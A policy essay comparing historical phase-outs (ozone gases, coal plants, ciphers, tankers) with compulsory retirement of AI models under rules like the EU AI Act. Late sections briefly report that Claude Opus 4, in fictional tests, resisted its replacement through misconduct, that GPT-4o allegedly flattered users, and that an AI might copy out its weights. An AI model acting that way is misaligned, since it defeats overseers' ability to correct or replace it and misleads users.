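Despite all this, the protocol has ended about 99 per cent of the production and use of the gases it set out to remove, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040. Unusually, scientists can also check compliance without anyone's cooperation, because CFCs mix through the atmosphere and total emissions can be estimated from air samples. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. A year later, measurements from Korea and Japan traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. The authorities there acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell back.

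### Coal plants and grandfathering

The Clean Air Act of 1970 set national emission limits for new power plants but left existing ones mostly to the states. From 1971 a new coal plant could emit no more than 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat in its fuel. Many older plants emitted several times as much. Lawmakers expected these plants to wear out and close, but the act set no deadline for closing them.

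An old plant could lose its exemption if its owner made any physical or operational change that increased its emissions. In 1977 Congress added New Source Review, a permit system for such changes. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) excluded routine maintenance, repair and replacement, and utilities and regulators then argued for decades about what was routine.

One of the first big cases concerned the Port Washington plant in Wisconsin, whose five units dated from 1935 to 1950. Its owner planned to replace worn-out steam drums and other major parts so that the plant could run until 2010 instead of closing in stages during the 1990s. In 1990 a federal appeals court agreed with the EPA that the work was not routine. In 1999 the Justice Department sued seven utility companies over similar projects, some of which had been done many years earlier.

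In 2003 the EPA tried to settle the argument over what counted as routine by setting a cost limit. Replacing parts would qualify if it cost no more than 20 per cent of the price of a new unit. The owner of a unit worth $1 billion could have spent up to $200 million on one project without losing the exemption, and could have rebuilt most of the unit through several such projects. A federal court struck the rule down in 2006 because the statute refers to "any physical change".

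The companies also disputed how to measure an increase in emissions. Suppose a worn-out unit emits 2 tonnes of sulphur dioxide an hour and runs for 5,000 hours a year. After a repair it still emits 2 tonnes an hour but breaks down less, so it runs for 7,000 hours and its annual emissions rise from 10,000 to 14,000 tonnes. Duke Energy argued that only the hourly rate counted. In 2007 the Supreme Court let the EPA use the annual total.

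Enforcement did eventually produce results. American Electric Power agreed in a 2007 settlement to spend an estimated $4.6 billion on cleaning up 16 plants. But the exemption had lasted a long time by then. GAO reported in 2012 that units in operation by 1978 generated 45 per cent of the country's fossil-fuel electricity in 2010 but emitted 75 per cent of the sulphur dioxide from fossil-fuel plants. They emitted about 3.6 times as much per unit of electricity as newer units.

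Economists have studied why exempting old plants from new rules keeps them open. Suppose an old plant produces power at $40 a megawatt-hour, rising by $1 a year as the plant ages, and a new plant would produce it at $50. The owner will replace the old plant after 10 years. If a law requires pollution controls only on new plants, and the controls add $8 per megawatt-hour, the owner will wait 18 years. If the law applies to both plants, and the controls add $12 per megawatt-hour at the old one, the owner will replace it after 6 years.

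The exemption can even increase pollution for a time. Suppose the old plant emits 6 units a year, an uncontrolled new plant 4 and a controlled new plant 1. Total emissions after 18 years are 92 units with no law and 108 with a law that exempts the old plant. The total stays higher with the law for more than 23 years, after which it is lower because the new plant is cleaner.

Howard Gruenspecht calculated in 1982 that stricter emission limits for new cars would raise their price, lead people to keep old cars longer and so increase some emissions in the short run. In 1993, Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue used data on 44 American utilities from 1969 to 1983 to estimate the effect of stricter rules for new power plants. They estimated that the rules had raised the average age of the utilities' equipment by about three years, but they did not find a clear effect on emissions.

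In 2012 James Bushnell and Catherine Wolfram found that owners also spent less on plants that could lose their exemption under stricter enforcement of New Source Review. An owner might put off a fuel-saving repair for fear that the EPA would call it a modification. Bushnell and Wolfram found no clear effect on fuel efficiency or emissions, though, so the lost investment may not have done much harm.

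There are reasonable arguments for some grandfathering. Adding controls to an old plant usually costs more than building them into a new one, and investors built the old plants under the law of the time. These arguments support giving owners several years to comply, but not omitting a deadline. In 1990 Congress capped national sulphur dioxide emissions from old and new power plants, in stages that began in 1995 and 2000, and let owners trade emission allowances. Old plants then needed allowances to cover their emissions, whether or not their owners had modified them.

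### Ciphers

A cipher becomes unsafe when attackers learn to break it, so its retirement date depends on a forecast of what they will be able to do. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets these dates for federal agencies, and many companies follow them voluntarily.

NIST has traditionally rated ciphers by security strength. A cipher has a strength of s bits if breaking it takes about 2ˢ operations. RSA, a widely used method for exchanging keys and signing documents, has a strength of 80 bits with a 1,024-bit key and 112 bits with a 2,048-bit key. Breaking the longer key therefore takes about 4 billion (2³²) times as much work.

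NIST planned to require 112 bits of security from 2011. In a 2009 discussion paper, *The Transitioning of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Sizes*, it admitted that "this is not so easily done" and that it needed to examine each class of algorithm and sometimes make adjustments. *Transitions* (Barker and Roginsky, 2011) set out a softer timetable. Agencies could keep signing documents with keys that provided 80 bits of security until the end of 2013 if they accepted the risk. After that, they could still check old signatures and read old files under an exemption called legacy use.

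Agencies could keep using one cipher, two-key Triple DES, until the end of 2015, but they could encrypt no more than 2²⁰ blocks (about 8 megabytes) with any one key. An attack on this cipher works better the more encrypted data the attacker has, so the limit reduced the danger while giving agencies five more years. Few of the extensions for ships or aircraft addressed the reason for the phase-out so directly.

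NIST enforces its phase-out dates partly through certificates. Laboratories test cryptographic products, and NIST can take a retired cipher off a product's list of approved functions. A product with no other approved cipher loses its certificate, and federal agencies then have reason to stop buying it. The website certificate industry's own rules similarly ended the use of 1,024-bit RSA keys at the end of 2013.

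The current phase-out is harder because longer keys will not help enough. A large enough quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to do certain calculations far faster than an ordinary computer, could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography at any practical key size. Nobody is known to have built one, but an attacker can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them if one is built later, so NIST cannot wait for that to happen.

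Mosca's theorem, a rule of thumb that NIST cites in its 2024 draft, shows how early a switch has to begin. An organisation is already late if X + Y is greater than Z, where X is the number of years its data must stay secret, Y is the number of years it needs to change its systems, and Z is the number of years until a quantum computer can break the old cipher. Suppose a hospital must protect records for 10 years, needs 8 years to change its systems, and expects such a computer in 15. It should have started three years ago, because any records it encrypts with the old cipher after year 5 will become readable before their 10 years are over.

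NIST settled its timetable for retiring quantum-vulnerable cryptography in October 2026, in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). It will deprecate RSA and elliptic curves after 2030, so data owners may keep using them at their own risk, and disallow them after 2035 (Help Net Security, *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption*, 2026). An executive order and a budget office memo of June 2026 set earlier dates for the most sensitive federal systems, which must use quantum-resistant methods for key exchange by the end of 2030 and for signatures by the end of 2031.

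According to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026), the draft report deprecated only 112-bit keys after 2030, while the final version deprecates every approved key size. The stricter rule makes sense because a longer RSA key offers little extra protection against a quantum computer. The plan is still looser than NIST's older guidance, which would have disallowed 112-bit keys from 2031. NIST relaxed that guidance because agencies would otherwise have had to move to longer keys and then replace those within a few years.

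Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer of the Department of Energy, called the 2031 deadline "way too late" in FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans*. But NIST's experience suggests that an earlier deadline may be hard to meet. Past changes of cipher took 10 to 20 years from the first standard to full use, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*, and NIST published the new standards only in 2024.

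The October timetable had stood for about five weeks when NIST said it would change it. On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by one of its Claude models, for certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two of the NIST standards meant to replace RSA depend on such problems being hard. According to an independent group of 21 cryptographers, the attack would take more computing than already known attacks at the key sizes in the standards.

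On 3 December NIST (2026) said it remained confident in the new standards and told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the move to them. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that NIST will publish an earlier timetable for retiring the old ciphers but has not yet given dates. On 2 December the National Security Agency had urged operators of military and intelligence systems to speed up immediately, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*.

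It still makes sense to hurry towards the new standards after the recent attack, because a large quantum computer will certainly break RSA and the attack does not threaten the new standards at their present sizes. The discovery also makes Z in Mosca's theorem less certain, because AI can now find attacks that human experts had missed. Anyone who was relying on having until 2035 would be sensible to leave a wider margin.

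### What sets the date, and what an upgrade does to it

The schedules differ most in what gives a product its date and in how an owner can change it.

| Case | What sets the date | Effect of an upgrade | Evidence of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tankers | Type and year of delivery | A double hull, or a change of cargo, ends the duty to retire | Ship registers, port inspections |
| Jets | Measured noise | A hushkit lets the jet stay | Fleet reports, aircraft registers |
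| HCFCs | Calendar and baseline | None; the limit is on the gas | Production and trade reports, air samples |
| Coal plants | No date; a major change ends the exemption | May bring the plant under the strict rules | Emission monitors, company repair records |
| Ciphers | Forecast of what attackers can do | Longer keys worked in 2013 but not against quantum computers | Product certificates |

A phase-out date based on age is easy to administer and hard to game, because a shipowner cannot easily alter the year in which a yard delivered a tanker. But age is only a proxy for danger, and it misclassifies a well-kept old ship just as a compute figure can misclassify a model. The condition surveys were meant to correct this, but they brought back the inspectors' judgement that a fixed date avoids. Measured noise was closer to what people near airports cared about, and limiting it gave airlines a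 reason to make jets quieter, though only as far as the limit required.

An airline could keep an old jet by upgrading it, but a utility lost its coal plant's exemption if it upgraded the plant too much. The coal rule is worse because an upgrade triggers the strict standard, so an owner can lose by making a useful repair. If every plant has to meet the same standard by a known date, the regulator no longer has to decide whether a new steam drum is routine maintenance.

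Withdrawal is easiest to prove for large objects with serial numbers, such as tankers and jets, because each is in one place at a time and many people see it. Even then, a jet can leave one country's fleet and stay in service elsewhere, and airlines sold many Stage 2 jets to countries that still allowed them. The EU's port bans reached further than a rule for its own ships would have, because they applied to any tanker coming to unload there.

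Ciphers are among the hardest products to phase out because anyone can copy one into a program. NIST can withdraw its approval of a cipher, but it cannot remove every copy. Regulators would have the same problem with AI models whose parameters are public. Federal plans for replacing old ciphers begin with an inventory because agencies may not know which of their systems still use them. A phase-out also cannot protect messages encrypted with the old cipher that someone has already recorded.

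## Retiring older AI models on a schedule

No law or bill appears to require developers to withdraw AI models because of their age, as governments required for single-hull oil tankers. The closest rules are in the EU's AI Act, which gives models already on the market extra time to comply with new duties. Companies retire their models quickly anyway, mostly to save money and simplify their range. A compulsory schedule would therefore matter most for models whose parameters anyone can download, and nobody can recall those copies once they have been downloaded.

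### The EU's transition rules

A company that put a general-purpose model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to meet the AI Act's duties for such models. A model from 2023 may stay on sale indefinitely if its provider complies, but some providers may still withdraw old models that they decide aren't worth documenting.

Under the European Commission's (2025) July guidelines, providers of these older models don't have to retrain them, or remove the influence of particular data, where that is impossible or where recovering information about the training data would be a disproportionate burden. They must disclose and justify each such case.

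The Act has separate transition rules for high-risk systems, which are complete AI products for sensitive uses, such as ranking job applicants. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for these systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change the 2027 deadline for general-purpose models.

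| Already on the market | Before | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Comply by 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) | Comply only after a significant design change |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Comply only after a significant design change |
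| High-risk systems meant for public authorities | The same two dates | Comply by 2 August 2030 |
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Mark their output as artificial by 2 December 2026 |

The exemption for high-risk systems covers a whole type of product. If a company lawfully sells one copy of a hiring program in November 2027, it can keep selling identical copies to private employers in 2035 without meeting the high-risk rules. A rival that launches a similar program in January 2028 has to comply at once. The Digital Omnibus moved the cutoff date, which gave companies 16 more months to launch exempt hiring programs.

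A significant design change ends the exemption, so a company that discovers a fault in its hiring program may put off a redesign because the improved version would have to meet every rule. Exemptions for American coal plants discouraged upgrades in the same way.

Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to make a provider recall a general-purpose model from the market, regardless of the model's age. The best-known government action against particular models, the American suspension of June 2026, targeted Anthropic's two newest models.

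### How companies retire their own models

OpenAI promises business customers in *Deprecations* at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model and three months for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires faster action. For example, it announced on 2 June 2026 that it would shut down an image model, gpt-image-1-mini, on 1 December. OpenAI said in an email reproduced in *Deprecation notice* that another round of shutdowns was meant to improve reliability and simplify the choice of models. Anthropic retires models mainly because of cost, which rises roughly in line with the number of models it keeps available.

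The best-known retirement is GPT-4o's. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT in August 2025 and then restored it for paying subscribers after they protested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Some users had become attached to it, and others wanted more time to move their creative work to another model. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1 per cent of users were still choosing it each day (OpenAI, 2026). That amounts to 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users.

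VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports a harsher view of the protests from one critic, who argued that GPT-4o's training had made it prone to flattering users, mirroring their emotions and reinforcing delusions, and that the campaign to save it was evidence of the problem. If he is right, demand for an old model is a poor guide to whether it should stay available. But users can want a familiar tool or a warmer tone without being deluded, and the protests alone can't show how many users the model had harmed.

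GPT-4o remained available after February through the API, the interface that lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Large organisations and universities could also switch on some older models in ChatGPT for a limited transition period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, set its own end date of 31 March for standard deployments, according to a reply to a customer's question in Patel (2026), *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well*. A law would have to specify which of these kinds of access it was ending.

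A retirement schedule would also have to specify what happens to a model's weights (its parameters). Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every model it has released, and of future models it uses heavily in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic also interviews each model before retirement and records any preferences, but does not promise to act on them. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

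Keeping the weights lets Anthropic bring a model back or study it later. But *On model weight preservation* argues that the company should break its commitment to keep them if it ever has to shut down a model with severely dangerous abilities, because an outsider could steal the weights or an AI system could copy them out. Which position is reasonable depends on the model. Deleting an outdated chatbot would have almost no benefit, while a stored copy of a model that could help build a biological weapon would remain a danger for as long as it existed.

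### For and against compulsory retirement

The case for compulsory retirement depends on four premises:

1. Older models have weaker safeguards, and flaws that attackers already know.
2. Some customers will go on using them for as long as they can.
3. Their developers cannot, or will not, repair them adequately.
4. Safer replacements are available.

GPT-4o's history supports the second premise. The third premise is the weakest, because some safeguards are separate programs that filter requests to the model. When Anthropic found the eleven-month gap in one of its filters, it could close the gap without replacing the model. A filter would be much less effective against flattery, which comes from the model's training and occurs throughout ordinary conversation.

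Opponents of scheduled retirement can argue that older models are usually less capable and so can do less harm, that products and research depend on them, and that the replacement may be more dangerous. The last argument applies more to accidents than to deliberate misuse. An attacker who wants the newest model can already use it, so withdrawing the old one only removes an option. But ordinary users would have to move to a model that can do more damage when it goes wrong.

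Suppose a company uses an old model to handle invoices. The model makes a harmful mistake in one task out of 1,000, and the average mistake costs $100. Its replacement makes one in 5,000, but it works with less supervision and has access to more systems, so its average mistake costs $2,000. Over 1,000 tasks, the expected loss rises from $100 to $400, even though the new model makes a fifth as many mistakes. The company could avoid this by restricting the new model's access, but a retirement law wouldn't require it to.

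Research and products that depend on older models are easier to deal with. Scientists need these models to repeat earlier experiments and compare generations, and a law could let them keep access under controlled conditions. A hospital that has tested its software with one model would need time and money to test it with another. That justifies a long notice period more than a permanent exemption.

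Anthropic reports that in fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against its own replacement and resorted to misconduct when the scenario left it no other way to avoid being replaced. The company also thinks, more speculatively, that retirement might affect the models' welfare. These concerns are a reason to retire models carefully, but they give little reason to oppose a legal schedule, since companies already replace models every few months.

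There is a good case for withdrawing a model with a serious flaw that its developer can't repair. The case for withdrawing a model merely because it is old is much weaker, since nobody has shown that age by itself makes a model dangerous.

### Four triggers, three models

Suppose that on 31 December 2027 the best model on the market scores 170 on a capability index, and a regulator is considering three older models.

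| Model | Released | Score | Harmful requests it answers | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | March 2025 | 140 | 2% | Keep; it is weak and its safeguards work |
| Birch | May 2026 | 158 | 40% | Retire; it gives attackers useful help and nobody can fix it |
| Cedar | February 2027 | 150 | 7% | Keep; its answers are too poor to help an attacker |

The regulator could use any of four triggers. A fixed date might remove every model released before 2026. An age limit might remove models 18 months after release. A distance rule might remove models more than 15 points behind the leading model. A safety test might remove any model that answers more than 5 per cent of a standard set of harmful requests.

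| Trigger | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Retired wrongly | Kept wrongly | Kept |
| Age | Retired wrongly | Retired | Kept |
| Distance behind the best | Retired wrongly | Kept wrongly | Retired wrongly |
| Current safety test | Kept | Retired | Retired wrongly |

The fixed date is easy to administer and easy for companies to plan for, but it can't cover a dangerous model released after the cut-off. The age limit does cover Birch, but only after it has been on sale for a year and a half.

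The distance rule makes the wrong decision on all three models because it removes the weakest ones first. It also acts as a hidden age limit. If the best score rises by 14 points a year, a model that leads the market at release can stay for about 13 months, while one released 8 points behind, like Cedar, can stay for only six. Small, cheap models would be removed first, whatever their safety record. A company could force its rivals' products off the market by releasing a stronger model. If each index score has a standard error of 3 points, Birch would appear to be more than 15 points behind about one time in four.

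The safety test comes closest to measuring what the regulator cares about. It wrongly fails Cedar only because it counts the harmful requests a model answers without checking whether the answers would help anyone, and better scoring would fix this. The test also lets a developer keep a model on sale by repairing it, as airlines kept older planes in service by fitting hushkits. But developers can game it in the ways described earlier.

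The regulator would probably do best to use a model's age to decide when to test it, and the test result to decide whether to retire it. With yearly tests, Alder would pass each time. If testers knew of Birch's flaw by May 2027, Birch would fail its test that month, six months before the age limit would have removed it. The regulator should also be able to order an extra test as soon as someone reports a serious flaw.

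### When a changed model counts as new

A developer could try to escape any of these triggers by altering an old model and calling it a new one. The Commission's guidelines contain two tests for whether an altered model is still the same model, and which one applies depends on who altered it. These tests deal with legal responsibility under the AI Act, but a retirement law would need similar ones.

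A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For an original trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁴. The European Commission expects a modification of that size to significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or risks. It set the threshold as a fraction because training a larger model on the same extra text takes more compute. It also concedes that few modifications now reach the threshold.

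The new provider has to document only its changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model is in the systemic-risk category, the modified one is too, and its provider takes on the extra duties.

A company that can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model took must use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if the original has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² if it doesn't. Suppose a systemic-risk model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations and another company adds 5 × 10²⁴. The addition is a sixth of the original, so the company is not a provider if it can find out or estimate the original's compute. If it can't, it becomes a provider because the addition exceeds 3.3 × 10²⁴.

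No such threshold applies to the original developer. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its main pretraining run, and everything the developer does to it afterwards counts as part of the same model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the Commission's draft with the final version, shows that the draft had let a provider's own modification create a new model. For models from before August 2025, Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) concludes that an outside company seems to come under the rules if it significantly changes the model after that date, while further work by the original developer doesn't create a new model. So if the original developer and an outside company each gave such a model the same training in 2026, only the outside company would have to comply before August 2027.

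The lifecycle rule would stop developers from delaying a model's retirement with a little retraining, but it would also retire a model that its developer had thoroughly repaired. Applying the one-third rule to developers would let a heavily retrained model stay, but compute is a poor measure of whether a model has changed. GPT-4o and o1 would probably count as the same model despite their very different abilities. Another developer could spend a third of the original compute on more text of the same kind and obtain a legally new model with all its old flaws. The threshold is also imprecise because the guidelines accept estimates with a 30 per cent margin of error, so a modification reported at 30 per cent of the original compute could really be 39 per cent.

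Distillation is even harder to classify. A developer could use a model it has to retire as the teacher for a new student, which might learn some of the teacher's flaws along with its skills. The student has its own pretraining run, so the guidelines would presumably treat it as new. The guidelines also leave the teacher's training out of the student's compute total, a question Recital 111 of the Act had left open.

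The European Commission acknowledges that its guidelines are not legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A retirement law could avoid much of the argument over whether a model is new by requiring it to take the test that the old one failed. If it also failed, it would have to be retired, whatever its name or history.

### Other ways to keep an old model in use

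The simplest way to evade the schedule is to rename the model. A company could withdraw Birch and sell the same file as Birch Classic. To catch this, a regulator could require developers to register a digital fingerprint, a short code that a program computes from the contents of the file. Matching fingerprints would prove that the two files are identical, but changing a single parameter changes the fingerprint, so a mismatch is little evidence that the model is new. An inspector would have to compare the parameters directly or check whether both models answer thousands of questions the same way.

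A company could also drop a model from its public list and keep running it inside another product. Under the AI Act's guidelines, a model counts as on the market when a company builds it into a chatbot or mobile app, or uses it for internal processes essential to a service it sells. If a foreign developer has clearly excluded the EU, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there becomes the model's provider. Lawmakers could use these definitions in a retirement law, but inspectors would still need access to the product's internal records, because customers usually can't tell which model is answering.

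Developers may also rush products out before a cut-off. The AI Act gives developers of high-risk systems a reason to do this, because one early sale exempts every later copy. A company could sell an unfinished program to a single friendly customer in November 2027 and start its main sales campaign a year later. It would lose the exemption if it changed the design significantly, so this only works for products that are nearly ready. Exempting only the copies already in use would remove the incentive. So would setting an end date for everyone's exemption, like the 2030 date for public authorities.

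A retirement law with long exemptions for existing customers can leave most of a model's use in place. Suppose 1 million subscribers account for 30 per cent of the use and 50 large businesses for the rest. A law that bars all subscribers and any new customers, but lets those businesses finish ten-year contracts, would end only 30 per cent of the use until the contracts expired. OpenAI's transition for large organisations isn't gaming, since no law requires the retirement. A legislature that copied that transition should set an end date and reduce the permitted use each year.

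### Why nobody can recall published weights

A company that offers a model only through its own servers can end public access by switching the model off. If it has published the weights, anyone may have downloaded them. The weights are an ordinary computer file that people can copy without limit and run on machines with no internet connection, and the developer has no list of who has a copy.

The developer may also have given up the legal right to ask for the file back. To count as free and open-source under the AI Act, a licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. Someone who has changed the model may pass it on under different terms. A user can therefore retrain it to answer requests that the original refused, then publish the result under another name.

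A recall order could still reduce the number of people who start using the model. The Commission could make the developer remove the official download, and large websites and cloud companies would probably stop offering the model, but existing copies would keep working. The Digital Omnibus makes some allowance for this limit in its ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. When users get round a provider's safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for the way it released the system, including as open source.

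A retirement date could make the problem worse, because a developer that has to stop selling a model might publish its weights just before the deadline, to please loyal users or keep the model in circulation. A law could forbid publication once a model has failed its safety test, but the more important decision comes before an open model is released, when regulators and developers have to judge it on the assumption that it will remain available permanently.

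### Lessons from tankers and ciphers

Governments could bar hospitals, banks and public agencies from using any model that has failed its test, wherever its developer is based, just as they banned single-hull tankers from their ports. Any exemption needs an end date, as the history of coal plants shows.

Regulators could safely assume that replacing single-hulled oil tankers with double-hulled ones would help, because the new ships carry the same oil with less risk of a spill. A new AI model, however, usually brings new abilities, so the regulator has to test it as well as the model it replaces. Software also doesn't wear out the way tankers do.

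Published models are more like ciphers. NIST can only withdraw its approval of an old cipher, which works well because the main people at risk are those who rely on it, and they can protect themselves by switching. Withdrawing approval from a flawed AI model would similarly protect the patients of a hospital that stopped using it, but not the victims of an attacker who had kept a copy.
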